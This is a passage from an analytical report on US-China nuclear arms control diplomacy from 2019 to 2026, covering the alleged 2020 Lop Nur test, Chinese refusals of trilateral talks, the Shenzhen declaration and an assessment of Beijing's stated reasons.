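His main point does not depend on parity, though. The United States and Russia set the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads with each other in mind. If the United States has to deter Russia and China at the same time, and perhaps fight one while deterring the other, a limit chosen for Russia alone may be too low. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, made this case in Geneva on 6 February, in a speech published as the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). He said New START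 had covered "exactly zero" Chinese nuclear weapons and dismissed the white paper as "insufficient". He also accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, the day Marshall Billingslea photographed China's empty seats in Vienna.

All this is a good argument for wanting China in the next treaty, but a weaker one for turning down Putin's one-year offer. China would not have come near 1,550 warheads in that year, and the offer would not have stopped Washington from approaching Beijing in the meantime. Gottemoeller warned the Senate Armed Services Committee that if the United States began adding deployed warheads, Russia could quickly pull ahead by loading more onto its existing missiles. The refusal would have made military sense only if the administration believed it needed extra warheads deployed within the year.

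DiNanno said that the United States had weapons in reserve that it could deploy, and that the answer to "how much deterrence is enough" would depend partly on the coming talks. In 2020 Washington had tried to press Beijing by threatening to let New START lapse. With the treaty gone, it raised the possibility of a larger American arsenal. That should worry China more than the earlier threat, but it also gives Chinese planners a reason to keep building nuclear weapons.

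The immediate request was fairly modest. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, described it later that month as multilateral talks on strategic stability, which might lead to arms control in the future. The State Department had briefed Chinese and Russian diplomats on DiNanno's main points on the day he spoke but, as Liang observed, he did not explain where such talks would take place or what each side would gain from them. The Trump administration had not explained this in 2020 either.

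### Beijing's reply

Chinese officials answered several times in one week. On 3 February, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian called Putin's offer "constructive" and hoped the United States would respond. He said it was "neither fair nor reasonable" to ask China to join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on February 3, 2026*, 2026).

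Two days later he called the treaty's expiry "truly regrettable". He said China's nuclear strength was not on the level of America's or Russia's, and "thus" it would not take part in such negotiations "for the time-being", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on February 5, 2026* (2026). State television's English version, CCTV+'s *China-FM Briefing/Russia/USA/Nuclear Treaty* (2026), has "at this stage" instead, so the exact phrase probably matters little. The word "thus" matters more, because with it he based China's refusal on the gap between the arsenals, which China is closing by building more nuclear weapons.

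In Geneva, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, also refused talks "at this stage" and called the United States the "culprit" for a worsening arms race. Asked on 6 February about Trump's new treaty, Lin said only that he was not familiar with the details and that Washington should resume its dialogue with Moscow (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on February 6, 2026*, 2026).

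At a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in May, China backed calls for a successor to New START, CGTN (2026) reported. China had also discussed strategic stability and multilateral arms control with Russia two days before the treaty expired, when a Chinese assistant foreign minister met Russia's Sergei Ryabkov in Beijing for one of their regular consultations.

### Two summits and an embassy statement

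Trump raised nuclear arms control with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. He wanted a pact capping the warheads of the United States, Russia and China, and afterwards said "This is the beginning", according to WDEF's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China*. He also claimed "a very positive response", but did not want to say anybody had committed. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* noted that Foreign Minister Wang Yi's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control.

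Wang announced "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and the White House adopted the phrase. China was now applying the term "strategic stability" to the whole relationship, including trade and politics, much as its experts had done in the unofficial talks. The United States had accepted this broader meaning without getting nuclear talks in return.

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The fact sheet the White House issued afterwards, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has one sentence on arms control talks, which says that Trump "advocated for trilateral arms control negotiations between the United States, Russia, and China". The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026) quotes that sentence and notes that the White House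 did not claim that China or Russia had agreed, and gave no timetable or format.

In 2019 Trump had said that the Chinese were eager to join. This time his staff said he had "advocated", which was at least honest, but they reported only what he had asked for and left out China's answer.

China's list of results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers subjects ranging from tariffs and artificial intelligence to two giant pandas, but not nuclear arms control. It also says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". This is a risk-reduction measure of the same general kind as the hotline the United States suggested in 2023, though China did not present it as a nuclear measure.

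On 8 October Sun Xiaobo, who had led the Chinese side in November 2023, called at the United Nations for stronger multilateral arms control, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). On 15 October the Chinese embassy in Washington told journalists that China was open to arms control consultations with the United States. It said the key was for Washington to respect China's interests and create the conditions for resuming consultations. This wording comes from a Chinese-language report by Sputnik, a Russian state agency, *中国驻美使馆：对与美讨论军控持开放态度，但需美方创造条件* (2026).

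Sputnik's text has "key interests" where Chinese officials normally say "core interests", the phrase that covers Taiwan. Sputnik may have translated the statement back into Chinese from another language, so the difference is probably accidental, not a softer demand. Three weeks earlier, Xi himself had asked Trump to handle Taiwan "with caution" to lay a foundation for "strategic cooperation", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026).

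The embassy statement is less encouraging than it may seem as a reply to Trump's call for trilateral negotiations. The embassy spoke of "resuming" consultations with the United States, which must mean the two-way meetings that China suspended in July 2024. Lin Jian had offered then to keep communicating on nearly the same terms. China was therefore repeating an old offer about two-way talks, a smaller request than trilateral negotiations.

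### What changed in the wording

The table compares China's main answers. The earliest is from a spokesperson quoted in Eurasia Review's *Bullish On Trilateral Arms Control And Bearish On New START*.

| Date | Speaker | Subject | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2020 | Foreign Ministry | Trilateral negotiations | "No intention of participating" |
| 11 June 2020 | Hua Chunying | Joining disarmament talks | "Not yet the right timing" |
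| 12 October 2020 | Geng Shuang | Trilateral negotiation | "China will never participate" |
| 27 August 2025 | Guo Jiakun | Joining US–Russian negotiations | "Neither reasonable nor realistic" |
| 27 November 2025 | White paper | Multilateral negotiations | All nuclear-weapon states should join "when conditions are ripe" |
| 3 February 2026 | Lin Jian | Joining disarmament negotiations | "Neither fair nor reasonable", "at this stage" |
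| 5 February 2026 | Lin Jian | Disarmament negotiations | Will not take part "for the time-being" |
| 15 October 2026 | Embassy in Washington | Consultations with the United States | Open to them if Washington creates the conditions |

In their answers of 2025 and 2026, Chinese officials did not repeat Geng's "never" or his talk of coercion and blackmail. The later refusals sound milder as a result, but "at this stage" shows no more willingness to talk than Hua's "not yet", which she said four months before Geng's speech. Chinese officials seem to switch between harsh and mild wording without changing their policy.

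China's answers have also become vaguer about the size of its arsenal. In May 2019 Geng described China's force as an order of magnitude smaller than the American and Russian ones. That no longer holds, because the American stockpile is now only about six times China's. Guo and Lin said instead that China was "by no means" on the same level. Official translations vary, so the Chinese phrase may be the same, but the looser English is easier to defend. Nobody repeated Fu's invitation to come down to the Chinese level.

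In 2025–2026, as in earlier periods, China demanded that the largest arsenals shrink first and claimed to keep its own forces at the minimum its security requires, even as those forces grew. It also wanted the United States and Russia to keep limiting each other's nuclear forces.

China's terms for two-way consultations did become stricter. In November 2020 Fu said that China was ready to talk to the United States. Since July 2024 China has required the United States to respect its core interests first, a condition that is mostly about Taiwan. The United States therefore faces a condition even for meeting, in addition to the deep cuts in its arsenal that China requires before negotiations. By October 2026 Trump had partly met the condition for meeting, whether or not he meant to, by leaving the $14 billion arms package on hold. Five weeks after the embassy's statement, Xi agreed to a dialogue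 on nuclear risks that included Russia.

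## Unannounced contacts and the Shenzhen statement of 2026

By the time Xi agreed to that dialogue, American and Chinese officials had been discussing nuclear weapons in private for much of 2026. The Americans mainly wanted to talk about an explosion they said China had carried out in 2020 at Lop Nur, its nuclear test site in Xinjiang.

### The explosion of June 2020

*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes Thomas DiNanno's speech in Geneva on 6 February 2026 as the first direct American accusation that China had violated the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions of any size. In 2019 the State Department had said only that China had "probably" carried out weapon-related tests or experiments the year before. DiNanno said that China had hidden its explosions by decoupling, or setting off a device in a large underground cavity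 so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. He also said China had been preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons of TNT.

Christopher Yeaw gave the details on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. He said a seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur, recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 GMT on 22 June 2020. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He estimated its size at 10 tons if nuclear or 5 tons if conventional. New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* notes that this estimate assumes an explosion in close contact with hard rock.

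The 10-ton figure therefore assumes that China did not decouple the explosion, as DiNanno accused it of doing. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that a cavity in salt had once reduced a test's apparent yield by a factor of 70, and that a cavity in hard rock might reduce it by a factor of 20 to 40. At those factors, a decoupled explosion that looked like 10 tons would have been 200 to 400 tons in rock, or as much as 700 in salt. Experts disagree about whether the rock or salt figures apply. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, think the site's salt lake setting suits decoupling, while Liang notes that China's earlier tests there were in granite or other rock.

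The size matters because weapon designers learn less from small tests. According to the National Academies, explosions below 100 tons are useful for checking safety and developing simple low-yield devices. With explosions between 100 tons and a kiloton, a country can also improve its warhead designs and confirm that compact ones work. China might want compact warheads to fit several on one missile.

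### What the monitors detected

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), a body in Vienna with more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories worldwide, at first seemed to contradict the Americans. On the day of DiNanno's speech, its head, Robert Floyd, said the network had detected nothing on 22 June 2020 consistent with a nuclear test explosion (CTBTO (2026)). But eleven days later he said it had recorded two very small events at 9:18, 12 seconds apart, and CTBTO published their estimated locations.

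Both statements can be true. The network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, and these events were far below that level. Floyd said that nobody could confidently determine their cause from this data alone. Yeaw had spoken of "a singular explosion", which does not quite fit two events. They were about 60 kilometres apart by the CTBTO's coordinates, though such faint signals are hard to locate precisely. One may have been an explosion and the other something else.

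China's documented tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Californian earthquake and tsunami group RCTWG (2026). Each whole step in magnitude means ten times as much ground motion, so even the weakest of those tests shook the ground about 140 times as hard as the 2020 event.

The best independent support for Yeaw comes from NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests. Its seismologists also found a signal from the Lop Nur region at 9:18. The waves that compress the rock were strong relative to those that shake it sideways, as expected from an explosion, which pushes outwards in all directions. But an earthquake can look much the same when only one good station records it. "I would not say that there's really strong conclusive evidence," said Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, in NPR's *U.S. releases new details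 on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

Even a confirmed explosion need not have been nuclear. By Yeaw's own figures, 5 tons of conventional explosive would have produced the same signal, and people set off such blasts in the region. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the CTBTO's records for 21 to 23 June with a more sensitive method that looks for signals resembling earlier events. He found 30 small events in the wider area, 20 of them between 6:00 and 15:00, and took the timing to hint that most came from open-pit mining and other industry. The disputed signal falls within the same hours. Kitov did not identify any of the events as a nuclear test.

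Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnels from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They caution that the site is large and that an underground test may leave no signs visible from above.

The public evidence is compatible with a small nuclear test but falls well short of proving one. American intelligence agencies may know more than they have published. China has also given some reason for suspicion. According to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, the State Department reported in 2020 that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to data from seismic stations on its territory.

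Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian called the accusation "completely groundless" on 11 February and said that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own nuclear tests. He had some reason to suspect this. In October 2025 Trump had said that the United States, which had voluntarily refrained from testing since 1992, would resume tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned that announcement just before he accused China. The accusation could still be true even if the United States had a motive for making it.

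Both governments have helped to keep the dispute unresolved by not ratifying the test-ban treaty. The treaty provides for on-site inspections, but only once it is in force, and nine more countries, including the United States and China, must ratify it first.

### Geneva, New York and Casablanca

On 24 September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, The Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration had been "quietly holding talks with China about its rapidly expanding nuclear arsenal" (Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests*, 2026). US and Chinese officials had met on the sidelines of multilateral meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. The Americans pressed the Chinese to respond to the nuclear test accusation, which the Chinese denied.

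The Americans also asked China to give advance notice of its ballistic missile launches and to be more open about how many nuclear weapons it has, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru's summary of the Journal's report. Govorit Moskva, a Moscow radio station, reported from the same article that the talks dealt with risk reduction and new verification methods, and that neither side was trying to draft an arms control agreement. The two sides planned another round for October.

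The United States had also asked for launch notices and greater openness in November 2023, and says it never received a substantive answer. This time Chinese officials at least kept meeting the Americans, in three cities within a year, while Beijing was still publicly holding off on consultations.

The setting probably made these contacts possible. Diplomats who are already in Geneva for a conference can talk over coffee without anyone announcing a visit or publishing a statement, so Beijing could take part without appearing to drop its demands over Taiwan. But outsiders cannot hold either government to what its officials said there. Most of what the public knows about the contacts also comes from American officials, who chose to speak to the Journal during Xi's visit.

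### New York in October

It is unclear whether the October round took place. Several diplomats told the Arms Control Association, on condition of anonymity, that P5 officials met in New York in the week of 5 October, alongside the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. None of the five governments has publicly described the meeting. Earlier in the year, American and Chinese officials had mostly talked between sessions of P5 gatherings, according to Sputnik's summary of CNN's reporting, so New York was the obvious place to continue. Yeaw and Sun Xiaobo, who still headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, both spoke at the UN on 8 October. But neither government has confirmed a separate US-China meeting, and no account of one has appeared.

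If they did talk that week, their public speeches can't have helped. Sun said the United States was "obsessed with absolute strategic advantages" and that nobody could challenge the international consensus against nuclear tests, according to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026). On the same day, Yeaw repeated the accusation about June 2020 at an American event that several diplomats called "confrontational". The US mission had claimed in its announcement of the event that the world had been "hoodwinked" into believing in a norm against nuclear testing.

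Yeaw correctly argued that the treaty's monitoring system cannot detect very small explosions. The United States had supported a possible remedy on 1 May, when it joined France and Britain in proposing that the P5 discuss better ways to monitor tests, including how to detect explosions of any size. China would have had a stronger reason to join such talks if the American mission had not called the norm against testing "an illusion". But a government certain it had not tested could have used the talks to clear its name.

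### Who proposed site visits

On 6 October, CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). Surprisingly, China had raised the idea, at meetings with US officials earlier in the year. The officials had discussed visits to the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons, and to their Chinese equivalents. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) attributes this to a single source who spoke to CNN. Sputnik reported that the United States was also willing to discuss visits to test sites, but Trump and Xi had not talked about any visits in September.

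Three days later, senior Chinese officials told *Arms Control Today*, the Arms Control Association's magazine, that they had not proposed reciprocal visits, contrary to CNN's report. In the magazine's account, they did not deny that the two sides had discussed visits.

Nothing published so far settles why the two accounts differ. The contacts were informal, so an American may have mistaken a Chinese diplomat's thinking aloud for a proposal. The American source may instead have credited China with an American idea to make it look less one-sided. China may also have made the suggestion and then withdrawn it once it was public, particularly as the denial came the day after Yeaw's presentation.

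The idea does not seem to have been embarrassing in China at first. On 7 October Guancha, a Chinese news site, repeated CNN's claim that China had raised it and compared such visits favourably with the three-way disarmament talks that Washington wanted. It added that in March China had shown diplomats from nearly 20 countries around "816", a retired nuclear facility in Chongqing. A tour of a retired site reveals very little about today's arsenal, but China could cite it as openness on its own terms.

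By these accounts, China had more to learn at American laboratories, where scientists have data from 1,054 nuclear tests, compared with 45 for China, while the United States was mostly interested in Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez had suggested that the United States, Russia and China open their test sites to one another for limited visits. Such a visit could reassure the Americans about current activity, but China would decide what they saw, and it would be hard to establish in 2026 what had happened in a tunnel in 2020. Earlier laboratory exchanges, in the 1990s, ended in American allegations of espionage.

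### The declaration of 19 November

Preparations for the summit raised American hopes. About a week beforehand, Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke by phone with Wang Yi. The State Department said they had agreed on the importance of talks between leaders "to advance goals such as denuclearization", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese FM had 'positive' call with Marco Rubio*.

Xi, Trump and Putin met for about 80 minutes in Shenzhen, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies, and issued a declaration of four short points. The first three deal with reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, and the immunity of state officials from international courts. The last has two sentences on nuclear weapons, in which all three men repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks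 and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has the full text.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on the sentence on nuclear war in 1985, and the P5 repeated it in January 2022, but the promise of a dialogue among these three countries is new. The leaders also committed themselves to "strategic stability". China conceded nothing by agreeing to that phrase, since Beijing uses it to describe the whole relationship between great powers.

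The declaration does not use the word "denuclearization" or mention limits, cuts or negotiations. It also omits the subjects that American officials had raised with China during the year: the alleged test, notice of missile launches and the number of Chinese warheads. China's own priorities are absent too, as the declaration does not mention no first use or Golden Dome, which Sun had criticised in October.

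The three governments could also fill several meetings of the dialogue with the promised discussion of proliferation, without discussing their own arsenals. The Americans could talk about Iran and North Korea, and the Chinese about Japan. In October China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, had accused an unnamed country, plainly Japan, of accumulating plutonium it did not need for civilian purposes (Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field*, 2026).

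### A cut of 2,000 weapons

On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that China was "going hot and heavy on building nuclear weapons" and that he would love it to stop. He said the Chinese replied that they would, but asked, "will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?" He called this "a hard thing" to do, according to the Arms Control Association.

The United States has about 3,700 usable warheads, so such a cut would leave it with about 1,700, nearly three times as many as China has now. The cut is far smaller than the one Fu Cong demanded in 2020, when he invited the Americans to come down to China's level. If retired warheads awaiting dismantlement counted, the United States could meet much of the demand by dismantling them as it already plans to do.

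If Trump's account is accurate, it is the first known case of China naming a specific American cut in return for halting its own build-up. But the account may be unreliable, because he was paraphrasing on television and did not say who had asked the question, when, or whether it was a serious offer. Chinese officials have not publicly confirmed it, and Trump had wrongly claimed in 2019 that Beijing was eager to join arms control talks.

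Xi did not mention any such exchange in the remarks that Xinhua released before the meeting. He called nuclear weapons a "Sword of Damocles" and said that the world should eventually prohibit and destroy them all, which is long-standing Chinese policy. But he left out the usual demand that the countries with the largest arsenals make deep cuts first. Li had made a version of that demand at the UN a month earlier, calling for "drastic and substantive reductions" by the country with the largest arsenal.

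Xi may have omitted the demand simply because he was the host and did not want to spoil the occasion by lecturing his guests. If Trump's story is true, someone on the Chinese side had put the demand to the Americans privately and gave a number, which suggests that China had not given it up.

### Rhetoric or a first step

Daryl Kimball called the outcome "useful but woefully insufficient" in Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He pointed out that the P5 had gone further in 2022, when they expressed a desire to work towards a world without nuclear weapons. He also did not think a dialogue on nuclear risks was new, because the P5 process already provides one, and he said that process had produced no tangible results on disarmament. He wanted all five countries to freeze the size of their nuclear forces, and the United States and Russia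 to return to sustained talks on a successor to New START.

Others were harsher. Charles Schumer, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, called the summit "a historic embarrassment", and Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, said that Trump had gained "a photo opportunity he didn't need". Even Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals. Trump told NBC that he rated the meeting a twelve on a scale of zero to ten. Wang Yi said that the leaders had established a "new paradigm" for relations among the three powers, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

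One can make a more favourable case for the Shenzhen statement than Trump or Wang did. Since 2019 China had insisted on discussing nuclear risks among all five powers, and Russia had wanted France and Britain included in any wider arms control talks. In Shenzhen, China and Russia both accepted the three-way format that Washington had been asking for. The United States had begun in 2019 by demanding that every warhead be covered, but it accepted a dialogue with no mention of limits. Xi also made the promise himself, whereas heads of state have never met in the P5 process. If trust has to start with the leaders, as some Chinese experts held, his promise should give his diplomats more freedom to talk.

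Kimball's comparison with the P5 process is still a fair warning. A dialogue on risks need not lead to the trilateral negotiation that Geng Shuang said in 2020 China would never join, so Xi has not agreed to that negotiation. Xi has also endorsed nuclear talks before, at Woodside in 2023, but no second consultation followed.

### No date for the dialogue

By early December 2026 the three governments had not announced a date, an agenda or the rank of the officials taking part. Wang said that they would maintain working-level coordination after the summit, but he did not connect this specifically to nuclear weapons. CNA's *US says China agreed importance of leader-level talks to advance denuclearisation* (2026) reports that Xi is due in Florida in December for the G20 summit. That gives him and Trump an early chance to settle the details.

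Unless Beijing sends officers who know China's nuclear forces and are allowed to discuss them, the Americans are likely to learn little more than they did from Sun in 2023.

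## How well China's stated reasons fit the record

Chinese officials have given three main reasons for refusing American requests. They say that China's arsenal is too small, that relations are too poor, especially over Taiwan, and that three-way talks are the wrong format. If one of these is the real reason, China's answers should change when the circumstances behind it change. The table lists the main requests according to whether they required China to talk, reveal information, admit inspectors or accept limits.

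| Date | Format | What the United States asked | China's answer | Reason China gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2026 | P5 | To talk | Takes part | None needed |
| May 2019 to October 2020 | Trilateral | To accept limits on all warheads, with verification | Refuses | Its arsenal is far smaller; the largest should be cut first |
| December 2019 to November 2020 | Bilateral | To talk | Says it is ready, but no meeting follows | The pandemic, which ruled out meeting in person |
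| November 2023 | Bilateral | To talk, and to reveal doctrine and budgets | Meets, but says nothing new | None in public |
| November 2023 to May 2024 | Bilateral | To reveal a little, through launch notices, a hotline and coordination in space | No substantive answer, by the US account | None in public |
| July 2024 | Bilateral | To talk again | Suspends discussion of a second meeting | Arms sales to Taiwan |
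| August 2025 to February 2026 | Trilateral | To talk, with limits to follow | Refuses | Its arsenal is far smaller; its policies and security environment differ |
| 2026 | Bilateral, informal | To answer a nuclear test accusation, reveal warhead numbers and give launch notices | Meets, and denies the test | None in public |
| September and October 2026 | Trilateral | To negotiate arms control | Offers bilateral consultations instead | Washington must first create the conditions |
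| 19 November 2026 | Trilateral | To talk about nuclear risks | Agrees | None needed |

### The gap in numbers

If the gap between the US and Chinese arsenals were the deciding reason for China's refusals, they should have softened as the gap narrowed. The ratio of US to Chinese warheads fell by half between 2020 and 2026, but China's answer on limits stayed the same. On 27 February 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called three-way disarmament talks "unfair and unrealistic" because of the gap, according to Yeni Şafak's *China rejects US demand to join trilateral nuclear disarmament talks* (2026). *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) had already noted that China remained reluctant to join American and Russian agreements as its forces caught up.

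Chinese officials could fairly answer that the other half of their argument is untested, because neither the United States nor Russia has made the deep cuts China asked for. The gap has narrowed since 2019 because China built more weapons. They could also point out that China still has far fewer deployed warheads. Rust (2025), in *Could China’s New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, puts China's total at 24, while New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 each.

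But because of that difference, a treaty like New START would have required little of China. Wu Riqiang (2019), a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, pointed out that China had almost no warheads that New START's rules would count, because it stored them apart from its missiles. A government that worried only about being outnumbered might have welcomed a treaty that held its rivals to 1,550 deployed warheads each and left it room to grow. The Trump administration wanted to limit every warhead, which would have been harder for China to accept, but no Chinese official is known to have proposed a treaty with New START's counting rules instead.

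The gap in arsenal size also can't explain why China left the American proposals of November 2023 unanswered. A hotline is as useful to countries with unequal arsenals as to those with equal ones. China has a launch-notice agreement with Russia, even though Russia has about seven times as many usable warheads as China, a wider gap than the one between China and the United States.

So the difference in warhead numbers is a reasonable ground only for refusing equal limits. This reason will weaken as China approaches the 1,000 warheads that the Pentagon expects it to have by 2030. The Strategist's *The complications that China’s build-up brings to nuclear balance* argues that China will no longer have this excuse by then. Guo Jiakun may have had this in mind in August 2025 when he also cited differences in policies and security environments.

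### Trust and Taiwan

Talks have to some extent followed the state of relations, as they should have if trust were decisive. China agreed to the consultation of November 2023 while the two governments were preparing a summit. It agreed to the Shenzhen dialogue after two more summits, in a year when Trump was holding back an arms package for Taiwan. In Yuan and Liu's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, Jingdong Yuan, who directs research on China at SIPRI, blames the many interruptions largely on American actions, including the arms sales, that Beijing sees as disregarding its fundamental interests.

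But China also refused when relations were improving. In spring 2024 it declined a second consultation on nuclear weapons but sent officials to Geneva to discuss AI. The quiet contacts of 2026 took place within months of the largest arms package ever announced for Taiwan, at a time when American officials were publicly accusing China of a secret nuclear test. China's answers to US proposals are also not closely related to the value of the arms sales.

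Tong Zhao explains in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) that when Chinese leaders speak of a stable relationship, they mean one in which the United States accepts the legitimacy of China's political system, coexists with it peacefully and respects China's core interests. He reports that senior Chinese officials increasingly hint that the two countries must discuss these matters before nuclear weapons.

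American officials generally believe that as relations worsen, governments should work harder to keep nuclear dangers separate from other disputes. According to Zhao, Beijing rejects this because it now considers the political problems more threatening than the risk of nuclear escalation. Better diplomacy alone won't settle this disagreement about which danger is greater.

The Chinese condition is also almost impossible to test, because only Beijing can say when the United States has shown enough respect. China can therefore cite a lack of respect or overlook it, depending on whether it wants to meet.

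### The format

China's objection to three-way talks implies that two-way or P5 meetings should fare better. Until November 2026 they did, but only slightly. The Diplomat's *China, US Butt Heads Over Nuclear Talks* (2016) describes Rose Gottemoeller, then the US under secretary for arms control, pressing for a fuller two-way dialogue in May 2016. China seemed unwilling, three years before Trump called for a three-way agreement. Hiim and Trøan wrote in *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (2021) that China was reportedly also unwilling to hold two-way arms control talks with the new Biden administration. In November 2026, China accepted in Shenzhen the three-way format it had refused for seven years.

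In Shenzhen, by contrast, the three leaders promised only to talk. Grouping the cases by what the United States asked for gives a much clearer pattern than grouping them by format. China has agreed to talk in all three formats. It has revealed information when it chose to, as it did before its Pacific missile test in September 2024. It has never accepted a limit on its arsenal or American inspectors at its nuclear sites. It came closest in 2026, when officials discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites.

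*The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry, 2025) similarly describes China as accepting transparency and risk reduction selectively, on its own terms. In October 2020, for example, Fu Cong answered American complaints about secrecy over China's weapons by calling China's strategy and intentions more transparent and predictable (CGTN, *Fu Cong*, 2020).

### Hiding, building and bargaining

If China were mainly protecting a force that survives by hiding, it would probably agree to talks but refuse inspections. Wu wrote in 2019 that China's deterrent relies on concealment and mobility, and that US–Russian-style inspections would undermine it. Inspectors need a list of the weapons' locations, which is also the information an attacker would most want.

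China relies less on hiding its nuclear forces than it used to. Satellite images show about 320 new silos, which cannot be moved. Some secrecy still helps, because an attacker who does not know which silos contain missiles has to aim at all of them. But Wu himself thought that Chinese secrecy came more from political and cultural traditions than from security needs, and that China could be much more open without endangering its forces. If he is right, the need for concealment explains why China refuses inspectors, but not why it keeps its warhead total secret or ignored the hotline proposal.

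China may instead want to finish its build-up before it accepts any restraint. John Dotson, editor of a Jamestown Foundation journal on China, expected in 2020 that Beijing would resist limits until it reached parity or near-parity with the United States and Russia. Wu (2025), in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, attributes China's attitude to its experience with the test bans. In 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to bring China into a partial ban before it had a bomb. By the time China signed the comprehensive ban in 1996, it had carried out far fewer tests than the United States, and the treaty froze that difference. Chinese officials concluded that the strong powers write rules for others once they have what they need. Since then, in Wu's account, China has put building its forces ahead of reassuring others about them.

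Dotson and Wu disagree about how many weapons would be enough. Wu thinks Chinese strategists could become interested in risk reduction once they believe their weapons can survive a first strike, which requires far fewer than parity. Rust also thinks a larger arsenal may make China more willing to discuss risks. The evidence favours Wu and Rust over Dotson. Zhao finds nothing in senior Chinese leaders' statements to show that they seek parity. In 2012 Xi reportedly called for "asymmetric" means of counterbalancing a stronger enemy, and one of his top generals used similar language ten years later. *Back from the Brink?* (Peczeli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the political scientist Fiona Cunningham found little sign that China is copying the nuclear postures of the Cold War superpowers, although she did find a gap between what China's nuclear experts say it needs and what it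 is building.

That gap is a problem for any theory in which China stops once it has enough. Zhao argues that the build-up is mainly political, because Xi expected American hostility to grow as China caught up and believed that a more impressive arsenal would make Washington more accommodating. China did not greatly expand its forces after Ronald Reagan announced his missile defence programme in 1983, or after George W. Bush left the treaty limiting such defences in 2002, so gradual improvements in American missile defence since then are unlikely to be the main cause. If Zhao is right, China has no obvious stopping point, because nobody can calculate how many warheads would win respect. He thinks Chinese leaders probably decide on the size of the arsenal step by step, which would give outsiders some chance to influence it.

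A build-up also doesn't require a country to refuse risk reduction. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline while their arsenals were still growing. Wu responds that a hotline could ease their fear of a surprise attack, but that China was more afraid of being too weak to retaliate, which a hotline couldn't change.

Others think China withholds talks to get something in return. Feng, Newsweek's China editor, argues in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* (2026) that Beijing uses the promise of dialogue, and the threat to withdraw from it, to win concessions from Washington. His main evidence is the $14 billion arms package for Taiwan that Trump still had not approved. Zhao had also suggested that, before joining arms control talks, China might demand an end to what it sees as American attacks on its political or economic system.

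Newsweek's summary of the article is wrong that this bargaining chip "works every time". After China suspended talks in July 2024, the Biden administration still announced more arms sales to Taiwan that year. The tactic works only on a president who wants the talks enough to make concessions for them, and even Trump may have delayed the arms package for other reasons.

### Too few people to negotiate

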